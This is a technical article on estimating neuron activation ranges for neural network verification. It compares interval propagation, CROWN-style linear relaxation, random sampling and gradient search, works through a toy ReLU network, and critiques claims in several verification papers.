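# Estimating neuron activation ranges by sampling and gradient search, and what such estimates can certify

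## Activation ranges and why verifiers need them

A neural network classifier turns a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per label and answers with the highest-scoring label. Small changes to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change that answer. Neural network verification tries to prove mathematically that no input in a specified set changes it. Failing to find such an input by testing, even with a clever search, does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten 8. A 200-step gradient attack with ten random restarts found no perturbation of size 0.1 that changed the label, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify the image as a 2.

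Most verifiers work through the network neuron by neuron. To do this, they need to know the range of values each neuron's input can take as the network's input varies. The quality of these ranges often determines whether the proof succeeds.

### Regions, ranges and two kinds of estimate

The *input region* is the set of inputs being considered, usually a box around an input x₀ in which each coordinate can differ from x₀'s by at most a radius ε. This box is also called an ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ distance between two points is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A network is *locally robust* at x₀ if every input in the box gets the same label as x₀. To check this, let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. The network is robust if, for every rival, the minimum of f over the box is positive.

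Each neuron computes a *pre-activation*, z, by adding a constant, its bias, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. It then applies an activation function to z, most often the ReLU, max(0, z), which changes negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The *actual range* of a neuron is the interval from its smallest to its largest pre-activation over the input region.

An *outer range* is an interval that provably contains the actual range. An *inner range* runs between values that somebody has observed on real inputs from the region, so it lies inside the actual range. If l and u stand for the lower and upper ends, then

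l_outer ≤ l_actual ≤ l_inner and u_inner ≤ u_actual ≤ u_outer.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property true when some input in the region violates it. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it decides every case. Outer ranges support soundness because they enlarge the set of possible outputs, and if the enlarged set satisfies the property, the true set does too. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) states this as a theorem. The converse is false, because the enlarged set can exceed the limit even when the true set does not. When the enlarged set exceeds the limit, a verifier that has only the outer bounds cannot tell whether the network violates the property, so it must answer "unknown".

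### Why nobody simply computes the actual range

Computing a neuron's actual range is the same kind of problem as verification. If we cut the network off at that neuron, the neuron's pre-activation becomes the output of a smaller network. The upper end of the range, u_actual, is the maximum of that output over the input region, just as robustness depends on the minimum of f.

For ReLU networks this optimization is NP-hard: an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the network's size would do the same for every problem in the class NP, and nobody has such an algorithm. The literature usually credits the result to the work behind *Reluplex* (2017), an early exact solver. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a version that a reader can check by hand. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a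 set of variables so that all of m clauses hold, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and four ReLUs for each clause:

- Three of the ReLUs each add 1/3 to the output if their part of the clause is true and nothing if it is false.
- The fourth subtracts the surplus. If k parts are true and k is at least 1, it subtracts (k − 1)/3.

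So a clause adds 1/3 when it holds and nothing when it fails. Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum, since Soltanalian proves that rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The maximum over the box is therefore (m − s)/3, where m is the number of clauses and s is the smallest number that any assignment leaves false. Anyone who can compute this maximum can decide whether the formula has a solution. The output is a weighted sum of one layer of ReLUs, as is the pre-activation of a neuron in the second hidden layer, so the difficulty of computing exact ranges starts at that layer.

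Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, so one can always find the maximum by checking the pieces one by one. With ℓ layers, n neurons per hidden layer and d inputs, there can be on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) pieces. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard complexity assumption, no general method does essentially better than this search. Soltanalian shows that the problem stays hard under a similar assumption after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

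These are worst-case theorems, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. But early exact solvers were slow even on small networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, note that Reluplex could take several hours for one input of a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Verifiers therefore use outer ranges instead of exact ones, and the practical issue is how loose those ranges are.

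### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest outer range comes from pushing intervals through the network layer by layer. Describe the box that encloses a layer's values by its midpoints μ and half-widths r. A linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b turns these into

new midpoint = Wμ + b, new half-width = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The ReLU never decreases, so for the activation step it is enough to apply it to both ends of each interval. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary runs of the network.

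Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and no biases. Write aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ) for the output of neuron i. Then

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

z₃ = 4a₁ − 2a₂, z₄ = 2a₁ + a₂

f = −2a₃ + a₄

The centre of the input region is (0, 1) and ε is 2, so x₁ runs over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 3].

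For z₁, the midpoint is 1 and the half-width is (2 + 1)·2 = 6, which gives [−5, 7]. The same rule gives [−10, 18] for z₂. Both intervals are exact because a linear function on a box reaches its minimum and maximum. After the ReLUs, a₁ lies in [0, 7] and a₂ in [0, 18]. The bounds in the second layer are then [−36, 28] for z₃ and [0, 32] for z₄, and the bounds on the output are [−56, 32].

The true output range is much narrower. Marzari and colleagues computed it with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that treats each ReLU as an on/off choice, and got about [−33, 18.9]. The minimum of −33 occurs at the input (2, 1.5). The maximum occurs at (6/7, 3) and works out by hand to 132/7.

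The trouble starts with z₃. To reach 28 it would need a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 0 at once. But a₁ = 7 happens only at the corner (2, 3), and there a₂ is 6. Interval arithmetic keeps no record that both numbers come from the same input. The real maximum of z₃ is 22, again at (2, 1.5). Running the network on the four corners of the box gives z₃ the values −4, −36, 12 and 16, so this one neuron has all three kinds of range:

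| Range of z₃ | Interval | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | [−36, 16] | run the four corners |
| Actual | [−36, 22] | solve exactly |
| Outer | [−36, 28] | propagate intervals |

The tightness of the intervals depends on the network as well as the method. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers with the interval bound in the training objective, which made the bound fairly tight. On networks trained in the ordinary way, the bound is often too loose to prove anything.

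### Linear relaxation and backward propagation

Tracking how each neuron depends on the input gives a better outer bound. Zhang and colleagues do this in CROWN, a method that many later verifiers build on. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, called a *linear relaxation*, and then expresses the output as a linear function of the input.

The lines depend on the neuron's outer range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU simply returns z, and if u ≤ 0 it returns 0; in both cases a single line is exact. If l < 0 < u the neuron is *unstable*, and the relaxation has to cover the kink at zero. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives

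slope u/(u − l), intercept −ul/(u − l).

The lower line is αz, for any α between 0 and 1.

A verifier can bound f from below by working backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron's output with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes the pre-activations as sums over the previous layer and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. The minimum of the resulting linear function over the box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

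In the toy network z₄ is never negative, so a₄ = z₄. The neuron behind z₃ is unstable with range [−36, 28], so its upper line has slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and intercept 36·28/64 = 15.75. Its output a₃ has the coefficient −2 in f, so the upper line applies:

f ≥ −2(0.4375z₃ + 15.75) + z₄ = −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.

Now a₁ has a negative coefficient, and its upper line over [−5, 7] is 0.583z₁ + 2.917. The coefficient of a₂ is positive, and with α = 0, the value Marzari and colleagues use throughout, its lower line is just 0. This leaves

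f ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

At the centre (0, 1) the right-hand side is −36.75. Subtracting 2·(1.75 + 0.875) = 5.25 gives a lower bound of −42. Exchanging the roles of the lines and repeating the procedure gives an upper bound of about 24.3. So CROWN narrows the range from [−56, 32] to [−42, 24.3]. The true range is [−33, 18.9].

More than four fifths of the remaining error at the lower end comes from the upper endpoint of z₃'s range. If the relaxation of z₃ uses the actual range [−36, 22] instead of [−36, 28] and all else stays the same, the slope falls to 0.379, the intercept falls to 13.66, and the lower bound on f rises from −42 to about −34.6. A verifier that uses 22 can therefore prove that the output never drops below −40, while one that uses 28 cannot, even though the property is true.

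For any unstable neuron, a wider range gives a looser upper line. The intercept −ul/(u − l) is the line's height above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is widest, and it grows when u rises or l falls. Because the ReLU is convex, the line over a wider range is never below the line over a narrower one within the narrower range. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the area between the lines and the ReLU as the relaxation error. A loose range adds no such error if it lies entirely on one side of zero, because the neuron is then stable and its line is exact. For example, the interval for z₄ reaches up to 32 although its actual maximum is 20, but CROWN's line for z₄ is still exact.

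A range can also be too narrow. The upper line lies above the ReLU only between l and u. If some input pushes the neuron beyond u, the ReLU rises above the line, so the two lines no longer enclose the function there and the bound on the output is no longer guaranteed. Verifiers therefore use outer ranges, even when those ranges are loose.

CROWN finds the hidden ranges by the same method, treating each neuron in turn as if it were the output and running a backward pass for it. It works through the layers in order from the first, so slack in an early range carries over into the ranges of all later layers. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation grows as m²n³. In 2018 this took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. To find the *certified radius*, the largest ε for which a verifier shows that the classification cannot change, Zhang and colleagues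 run a binary search over ε and recompute every range at each step.

Some networks use S-shaped activation functions instead of the ReLU, mainly the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. Verifiers enclose these curves between straight lines, using chords, which join two points of the curve, and tangents, which touch it at one. No range makes such a neuron exactly linear, so every neuron adds some slack. In general both lines depend on l and u, whereas for an unstable ReLU only the upper one has to. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small sigmoid network in which one output varies over [0.127, 0.392], while the linear bounds give [0.039, 0.495], an interval 72% wider.

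### How current verifiers obtain their ranges

The annual competition of verification tools gives a fair picture of current practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient ascent to tighten the hidden ranges and the final bound together. This is sound because every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line.

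In the toy network, the upper bound on z₃ depends on the choice of α in the lower line for a₂. A backward pass with α = 0 gives 28, which is no better than interval arithmetic, while α = 7/24 gives 24.5. Using 24.5 in the calculation above, with everything else unchanged, raises the lower bound on f to about −37.8, which is enough to prove that the output stays above −40.

If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits an unstable neuron into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, in each of which its ReLU is linear. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that plain bound propagation handles each neuron independently and may not benefit from these sign constraints. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for extra multipliers that incorporate the constraints into the bounds. The verifier then alternates between tightening and splitting until it proves every case or finds an input that violates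 the property. Much recent work focuses on tightening the ranges of hidden neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), for instance, uses linear constraints to do this at any layer without calling an external solver.

Other tools propagate richer shapes than boxes. PyRAT (third) and CORA (sixth) use zonotopes, which represent each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of error terms. Neurons share these terms, so zonotopes keep some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. NNV (fifth) uses star sets, which it can propagate exactly or with some over-approximation. Vibecheck (second) combines several of these techniques.

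Exact ranges can also matter less than the theorems suggest. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances. But the benchmarks also include networks that it has trouble verifying. On six image classifiers trained to be robust, it ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. For one of the six, it ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

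One entrant, SobolBox, computes an inner estimate of the output range. It runs the network on sampled inputs, uses optimization to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports that a property holds if the range it has found excludes a violation. These answers are "high-confidence but unsound", according to its own description.

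## Estimating ranges by random sampling

The simplest way to get an inner range is to run the network on random inputs from the region and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron. This is easy to program and works very well on a network with two inputs. But it usually finds only a small part of the actual range when the network has hundreds of inputs, and adding more samples barely helps.

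### The algorithm and its cost

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, a preprint of the work that Xue and colleagues later published, give the procedure:

1. Draw n inputs uniformly at random from the box of radius ε around x₀.
2. For every neuron, set the lower end of its range to +∞ and the upper end to −∞.
3. Run the network on each input. If a neuron's pre-activation lies below its lower end or above its upper end, move that end to the new value.

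A layer of kᵢ neurons that receives kᵢ₋₁ inputs requires kᵢkᵢ₋₁ multiplications per sample. Evaluating n samples therefore takes O(n Σ kᵢkᵢ₋₁) operations. For a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the sum is 118,400 multiplications per sample.

One batch of samples serves all neurons, because a single run of the network computes every pre-activation. Different neurons may reach their maximum on different inputs, so each neuron's range is recorded separately. Sharing the batch makes the neurons' errors dependent, because if no sample lands near some corner of the box, that corner is missing from every neuron's estimate. The inner ranges are still valid, and the dependence matters only for some of the statistical guarantees based on sample size. One theorem of Marzari and colleagues assumes fresh samples for each neuron, while the algorithm in the journal version,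 Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), uses one batch for all of them.

In practice, running time depends a lot on the hardware. On a 32-core processor, with 1,000 samples per image, Wu and colleagues' tool DualApp took 14.7 seconds on a four-layer convolutional network, while four competing tools that do not sample took about one second. Across their sigmoid networks, DualApp took roughly three to forty times as long as the other tools, though Wu and colleagues call the difference "a little more time".

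Marzari and colleagues' method, PT-LiRPA, feeds sampled ranges into a verifier such as CROWN. They used 350,000 samples per estimate on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. Finding the certified radii for ten test images took 120 to 253 rounds of range estimation, depending on the network. They report that all rounds together took 0.22 to 0.48 seconds, or 0.001 to 0.004 seconds per round.

These times look too short. One of the networks has 3,072 inputs and 2,048 neurons per layer, so 350,000 samples require 2.2 trillion multiplications in the first layer alone, and about as many additions. The card's peak rate is about 39 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the first layer should take at least 0.11 seconds per round, but the reported average for the whole network is 0.004 seconds. Perhaps the timer stopped before the card had finished its work, which is a common mistake when timing such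 programs. At 0.11 seconds per round, the 120 rounds for this network would take almost 14 seconds. That is still practical, but a noticeable part of the 82 seconds that the whole certification took.

### Two inputs

The toy network from the previous section shows sampling at its best. Marzari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from its input region, with these results:

| Neuron | Actual range | Range from 10,000 samples |
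|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−5, 7] | [−4.96, 6.97] |
| z₂ | [−10, 18] | [−9.91, 17.98] |
| z₃ | [−36, 22] | [−35.96, 21.9] |
| z₄ | [0, 20] | [0, 19.91] |
| f | [−33, 18.9] | [−32.82, 18.8] |

Each sampled range covers at least about 99% of the actual range. Interval propagation puts the upper end of z₃'s range at 28, while the sampling estimate is off by only 0.1. Each sample is a real run of the network, so it preserves the dependence between a₁ and a₂ that interval propagation loses.

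The maximum of z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ is 7, at the corner (2, 3), and we can calculate how close the samples should get to it. The inputs that come within δ of the maximum form a triangle at that corner with area δ²/4. The box has area 16, so a sample lands in the triangle with probability δ²/64, and the best of 10,000 samples falls short of the maximum by about 0.07 on average. Taking four times as many samples halves this shortfall.

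With d inputs, the region near the corner shrinks like δᵈ instead of δ², so halving a small shortfall takes 2ᵈ times as many samples.

### 784 inputs

MNIST images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. A neuron that adds up 784 inputs, each varying independently and uniformly over [−ε, ε], has a maximum of 784ε, reached when every input equals ε.

A uniform variable on [−ε, ε] has variance ε²/3. Variances of independent variables add, so the sum has variance 784ε²/3 and standard deviation

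28ε/√3 ≈ 16.2ε.

The sum of so many independent terms follows a normal distribution very closely. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is about 52ε, or 7% of the true maximum. With 350,000 draws, the largest is on average 4.65 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 75ε, or 10% of the true maximum.

The expected maximum of n samples is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This bound grows so slowly that even a billion samples would reach only about 13% of the true maximum on average. Fewer than one sample in 10¹²⁷ reaches half the true maximum.

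Equal weights are the worst case for a neuron of this kind. In general, with weights wᵢ, the pre-activation can move away from its value at the centre by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, and its standard deviation is ε√(Σwᵢ²/3). If mₙ is the average maximum of n normal draws, in standard deviations, then as long as many inputs contribute, the samples find a share of about

mₙ √(Σwᵢ²) / (√3 Σ|wᵢ|).

For normally distributed weights, this gives about 8% with 1,000 samples and 12% with 350,000. Sampling does much better on a neuron that depends on only a few inputs. For neurons in deeper layers, the calculation is only approximate. But when ε is small, the network is often close to linear over the box, and the neuron's gradient then replaces the weights in the calculation.

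The same effect appears in earlier work on noise. A theorem in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares random noise with the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's label. To change the label with a fixed small probability p, the noise must be larger than that perturbation by a factor of at least √d/√(2 ln(2/p)), where d is the number of inputs. The required factor grows as √d. With 784 inputs and p = 1/1,000, it is at least 7. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and other kinds of noise, including uniform noise in a box.

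### Sampling only the corners

A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, so it seems sensible to draw only corners, setting each input to −ε or +ε by a coin toss. Each input then has variance ε² instead of ε²/3. The standard deviation of the sum rises by a factor of √3, from 16.2ε to 28ε, and so does the expected maximum:

| Samples | Share of the maximum, whole box | Share of the maximum, corners only |
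|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 13.8% |
| 350,000 | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 12.6% | 21.7% |

Sampling corners improves the estimate without extra computation. Sampling a thousand corners finds more of the range than sampling 350,000 points from the whole box. But a box with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and nearly all of them have about as many inputs at −ε as at +ε, so the inputs' contributions mostly cancel.

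Corner sampling can also fail in small networks. In the toy network, z₃ reaches its maximum of 22 on one side of the box, between two corners. Its largest value at any corner is 16, so drawing more corners doesn't help, while 10,000 samples from the whole box give 21.9. Sampling both the corners and the whole box avoids this problem, and the wider of the two inner ranges is still an inner range.

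### Why the results stop improving after 1,000 samples

Both DualApp papers look at how the number of samples affects the certified radius. DualApp uses the sampled ranges to choose the straight lines around each activation function, so the radius depends on them. It then checks the lines against the outer range so that the result stays sound. On a fully connected network trained on MNIST, Wu and colleagues found that the radius grew with the number of samples up to 1,000, then almost stopped growing. Their explanation is that more samples cannot improve the inner range any further. Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight networks. In the example they show, a network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons trained on images of clothing, the radius again levelled off at about 1,000 samples. They conclude that the range "cannot be improved by simply running more simulations". The running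 time kept growing in proportion to the number of samples.

Stopping at 1,000 samples may well be sensible, but the explanation is wrong. Any sampled maximum levels off like this, however far it is from the true one. If the samples are independent and ties have probability zero, each of the first 1,001 is equally likely to be the largest, so the 1,001st exceeds all the earlier ones with probability 1/1,001, whatever the network. Going from 1,000 samples to 2,000 leaves a neuron's maximum unchanged with probability 1/2. A plot of the maximum against the number of samples soon looks flat.

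The actual ranges are easy to compute in the clothing example. Its images also have 784 pixels, and with a single hidden layer, every hidden pre-activation is a weighted sum of pixels. By the formula above, 1,000 samples cover around a tenth of the range unless a few pixels dominate. Doubling the number of samples widens the sampled range by about 6%. Interval propagation gives the exact range of these neurons with the compute of two runs.

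The papers' own comparison with gradient search also shows that sampling could be improved on. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on 16 sigmoid networks, and gradient search gave a larger certified radius every time. The certified radius is an indirect measure of the range, since it also depends on how DualApp chooses its lines. But if 1,000 samples had already covered the actual ranges, gradient search could not have found wider ones.

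Marzari and colleagues tried larger samples on six MNIST networks. They estimated how far each neuron's sampled minimum was from the true one, using the gaps between the most extreme samples. On average, the estimated error was 10.2% with 10,000 samples, 9.4% with 100,000 and 8.3% with 350,000. Taking 35 times as many samples therefore reduced the estimated error by less than a fifth. On three of the six networks, the estimated error rose between 10,000 and 100,000 samples. The percentages are relative to the size of the smallest observed value, so an error of 8% does not mean that the samples covered 92% of the range.

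Underestimated ranges cause errors outside verification too. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme allows additions and multiplications but cannot compute a ReLU, so designers replace each ReLU with a polynomial that is accurate only over a fixed range, which they usually estimate from sample inputs. Outside that range the polynomial diverges quickly, and one neuron that leaves its range can ruin the whole output. Kern and colleagues wrote an algorithm to search for inputs that cause this. On one image classifier, it found small changes that corrupted the output for about 47% of ordinary inputs. The sampled ranges had looked adequate because ordinary inputs rarely push a neuron outside them.

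### Placing the samples better

DualApp and PT-LiRPA both sample uniformly, and neither compares this experimentally with other ways of placing the samples. For the sum of 784 inputs, though, we can work out what some alternatives can achieve.

Stratified sampling divides the region into parts of equal volume and draws the same number of samples from each. This prevents clusters and gaps but hardly helps here. Halving the range of every input creates 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, far too many to sample. With coarser divisions, the limit of √(2 ln n) standard deviations still holds, because n samples spread evenly over the box land in any given subset of it equally often on average, whether or not they are independent. That limit is 7.7% of the maximum for 1,000 samples and 10.4% for 350,000.

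Branch and bound can also concentrate the samples. When PT-LiRPA splits a ReLU into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, it samples again in each case and discards the inputs that don't satisfy the condition. Marzari and colleagues report that it typically discards fewer than 5% of the samples. This can't be true of both cases if they draw from the same box, because an input that fails one condition satisfies the other, so if one case discards 5%, the other discards 95%. In the toy network, z₁ is negative on three eighths of the box, so the two cases discard 37.5% and 62.5%. After a series of splits, very few samples may be left.

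Importance sampling draws more inputs from the parts of the region where extreme values are likely. For the sum of 784 inputs, this means making values near +ε more likely than values near −ε. If each input equals +ε with probability 0.9 and −ε otherwise, a typical sample reaches 80% of the maximum. But the right sampling bias depends on the neuron. A neuron with the opposite weights needs the opposite bias, so one batch no longer works for the whole network. The method also requires first determining whether increasing each input raises or lowers each neuron's activation.

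A few extra runs can provide some of this information. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers perturbations that can take any direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. For a linear neuron, one run at the centre and one along each of m random directions are enough to find the best combination of those directions. That combination achieves about √(m/d) of the largest change possible for a perturbation of the same Euclidean length. With d = 784 inputs, 79 runs (m = 78) achieve about 32% of the largest change, while the best of 1,000 random directions achieves about 12%. With m = 784, the runs determine the neuron's whole gradient, and the signs of its entries identify the corner where a linear neuron has its exact maximum.

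## Estimating ranges by gradient search

Random sampling does badly with hundreds of inputs because the inputs move independently and their effects mostly cancel. The gradient of a neuron's pre-activation gives the direction in which to move each input. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the pre-activation changes as input i increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as one run of the network. A search can then move all the inputs so that their effects add up, and record the value it reaches. That value comes from a real input, so the result is still an inner range.

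### One step per neuron

DualApp, the tool that Wu and colleagues built, offers this as an alternative to sampling. For a neuron with pre-activation z(x), step length a and centre x₀, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of z at x₀ and keep only the signs of its entries, s = sign(∇z(x₀)).
2. Step down to x₀ − a·s, clip any input that has left the region, run the network and store z as the lower end of the range.
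3. Step up to x₀ + a·s, clip, run the network and store z as the upper end.

A full step, with a = ε, moves every input with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its interval. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way of producing misclassified inputs, makes the same move but follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. Xue and colleagues list FGSM among the attacks that could improve their estimates, although their own algorithm already takes the same kind of step.

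For a neuron in the first hidden layer, one full step is exact. Its pre-activation is z(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is w everywhere, and

z(x₀ ± ε·sign(w)) = z(x₀) ± ε Σ|wᵢ|.

No point in the box gives a larger z, since input i can change z by at most ε|wᵢ|. For the sum of 784 inputs, one step therefore reaches the true maximum, while 350,000 random samples reach about 10% of it. Interval propagation gives the same exact range for these neurons with less computation, so gradient search is only worth using from the second layer on.

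In deeper layers, if no ReLU feeding the neuron switches on or off anywhere in the box, the neuron is linear there, so one full step is still exact. If any does switch, the gradient at the centre may point the wrong way further out.

### A neuron in the second layer

In the toy network of Marzari and colleagues, z₃ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ has the actual range [−36, 22]. At the centre (0, 1), z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 4, so both first-layer ReLUs are on and

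z₃ = 4(2x₁ + x₂) − 2(−3x₁ + 4x₂) = 14x₁ − 4x₂.

The gradient is (14, −4) and its signs are (+, −). A full step down leads to (−2, 3), where z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 18, so z₃ = −36, which is the true minimum. A full step up leads to (2, −1), where z₁ = 3 and z₂ = −10, so z₃ = 12. The one-step range is therefore [−36, 12].

The estimated upper end is too low because the second ReLU switches off between the centre and the new input. Once a₂ is zero, z₃ = 8x₁ + 4x₂, so x₂ should rise instead of fall to increase z₃. The formula for the centre would give 32 at (2, −1), which is above even the outer bound of 28. The method therefore has to run the network on the new input and cannot calculate the range from the gradient alone.

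A search for one neuron can also improve the estimated range of another. The upward search for z₁ ends at (2, 3), and the run that computes z₁ there can also compute z₃, which is 16. DualApp's algorithm uses each search only for the neuron it targets. Recording every neuron's value in every run would widen the estimated range of z₃ to [−36, 16] with little extra computation.

A verifier that treated 12 as the true maximum could draw the upper line for this ReLU too low and lose its guarantee.

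### Many steps and random restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each step. To look for the maximum, it repeats

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + η·sign(∇z(xₜ))),

where η is the step size and "clip" moves any input that has left [x₀ᵢ − ε, x₀ᵢ + ε] back to the nearer end. For the minimum, the plus sign becomes a minus. The search keeps the most extreme value found at any step, which need not be the last one. It can then start again from random points in the box and keep the best result overall.

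For z₃, starting at the centre with η = 0.5, the search for the maximum goes as follows:

| Step | Input | z₃ | Signs of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | −4 | (+, −) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | (+, −) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 8 | (+, +) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | 14 | (+, +) |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 20 | (+, +) |
| 5 | (2, 1.5) | 22 | undefined |

The second ReLU switches off between steps 1 and 2, and the search reverses direction in x₂. After five steps it reaches the true maximum of 22. This point lies on an edge of the box, between two corners, where the second ReLU switches on again, so a full step from the centre cannot land on it. The downward search reaches −36 in four steps. Together the two searches give the actual range, [−36, 22], while interval propagation gives [−36, 28]. The search does not prove that 22 is the maximum; that requires an upper bound or an exact solver, which can start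 from the point where the search stopped.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses PGD with 200 steps and four random restarts to compare one layer of a network with a second network trained to reproduce that layer's output. The search looks for the input within a box that makes the two outputs differ most. It maximizes the largest difference over all outputs at once, which takes much less compute than finding a separate range for every neuron. The largest difference found is a lower bound on the worst case, and the verifier CORA computes an upper bound. The paper also uses PGD to look for the perturbation that most reduces the overlap between the top 20 features before and after it is applied.

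### Where gradient search fails

**Step size.** With η = 2, the search for the maximum of z₃ goes from 12 to 20, then alternates between 16 and 20 because it keeps jumping over the point where x₂ = 1.5. Any fixed step can do this. Once x₁ has reached 2, z₃ falls by 4 for each unit that x₂ is away from 1.5, and the better of the two points on either side is at most η/2 away, so the error is at most 2η. Reducing η during the search removes this error, but the steps must still be large enough in total to cross the box, which is 2ε wide. A 200-step search from a random start therefore needs an average step of at least ε/100 to be sure of reaching the far side.

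**Inactive ReLUs.** A ReLU that is off passes no gradient back, so the search follows the pre-activation z₃ and not the output a₃. At the centre z₃ is −4, so a₃ and its gradient are both zero. The same problem can arise with ReLUs in earlier layers, as the toy network's output f = −2a₃ + a₄ shows. At the centre a₃ contributes nothing to the gradient of f, which is (1, 6). A full step down leads to (−2, −1), where f = 2, and a full step up leads to (2, 3), where a₃ has switched on and f = −12. Because the step up ends at the lower value, the algorithm as Wu and colleagues write it would store 2 as the lower end and −12 as the upper end. Taking the smallest and largest of all observed values, including f = 6 at the centre, gives a valid inner range of [−12, 6]. The actual range is about [−33, 18.9].

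More steps don't help from this starting point. With η = 2, the second descent step leads to (0, −1), where both first-layer ReLUs are off. There f = 0 and the gradient is zero, so the search stays there, 33 above the true minimum.

**Local optima.** All the points around (0, −1) give f = 0, so the search has found a flat local minimum. Random restarts are the usual remedy, and they work well in this network. With small enough steps, any start with z₃ > 0 leads to the true minimum at (2, 1.5), and these starts make up about 40% of the box. The probability that every random start falls outside this region is 13% with four starts and 0.6% with ten. In a large network, nobody knows what share of starts lead to the true minimum. Ten restarts were not enough for Gowal and colleagues' handwritten 8, and because the problem is NP-hard, no known efficient search always succeeds.

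Both DualApp papers say that their method finds "locally optimal" bounds, but a single gradient step doesn't guarantee even a local optimum. In the example, one step reaches the point (2, −1), where z₃ = 12. This is not a local maximum, because increasing x₂ from −1 increases z₃.

**Saturated sigmoids.** The derivative of the sigmoid, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is 0.25 at z = 0 but only about 0.00005 at z = 10, where the curve is almost flat. Using only the signs of the gradient keeps the steps from shrinking, but a saturated neuron has almost no influence on those signs, even if further from the centre it would leave the flat part of its curve and matter a great deal. Rounding can remove its influence entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(z) rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 17, so the computed derivative is exactly 0. For tanh this happens at about 9.

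### Cost, and the comparison with sampling

Instead of one shared batch, gradient search needs two searches per neuron, one in each direction. In the one-step method both searches share a gradient. For a network whose i-th layer has kᵢ neurons, Wu and colleagues give the cost of the one-step method as

O(Σᵢ kᵢ Σⱼ≤ᵢ kⱼkⱼ₋₁),

where the inner sum is the cost of one pass from the input to layer i. Xue and colleagues call this higher than the cost of sampling, but that depends on the number of samples n. Take the network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The formula gives 49 million multiplications for one pass per neuron. The method needs about three such passes, one backward for the gradient and two forward for the new inputs, so the total is about 150 million. Sampling 1,000 inputs takes 118 million. As a rough rule, one-step search is cheaper if the network has fewer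 than n/3 neurons.

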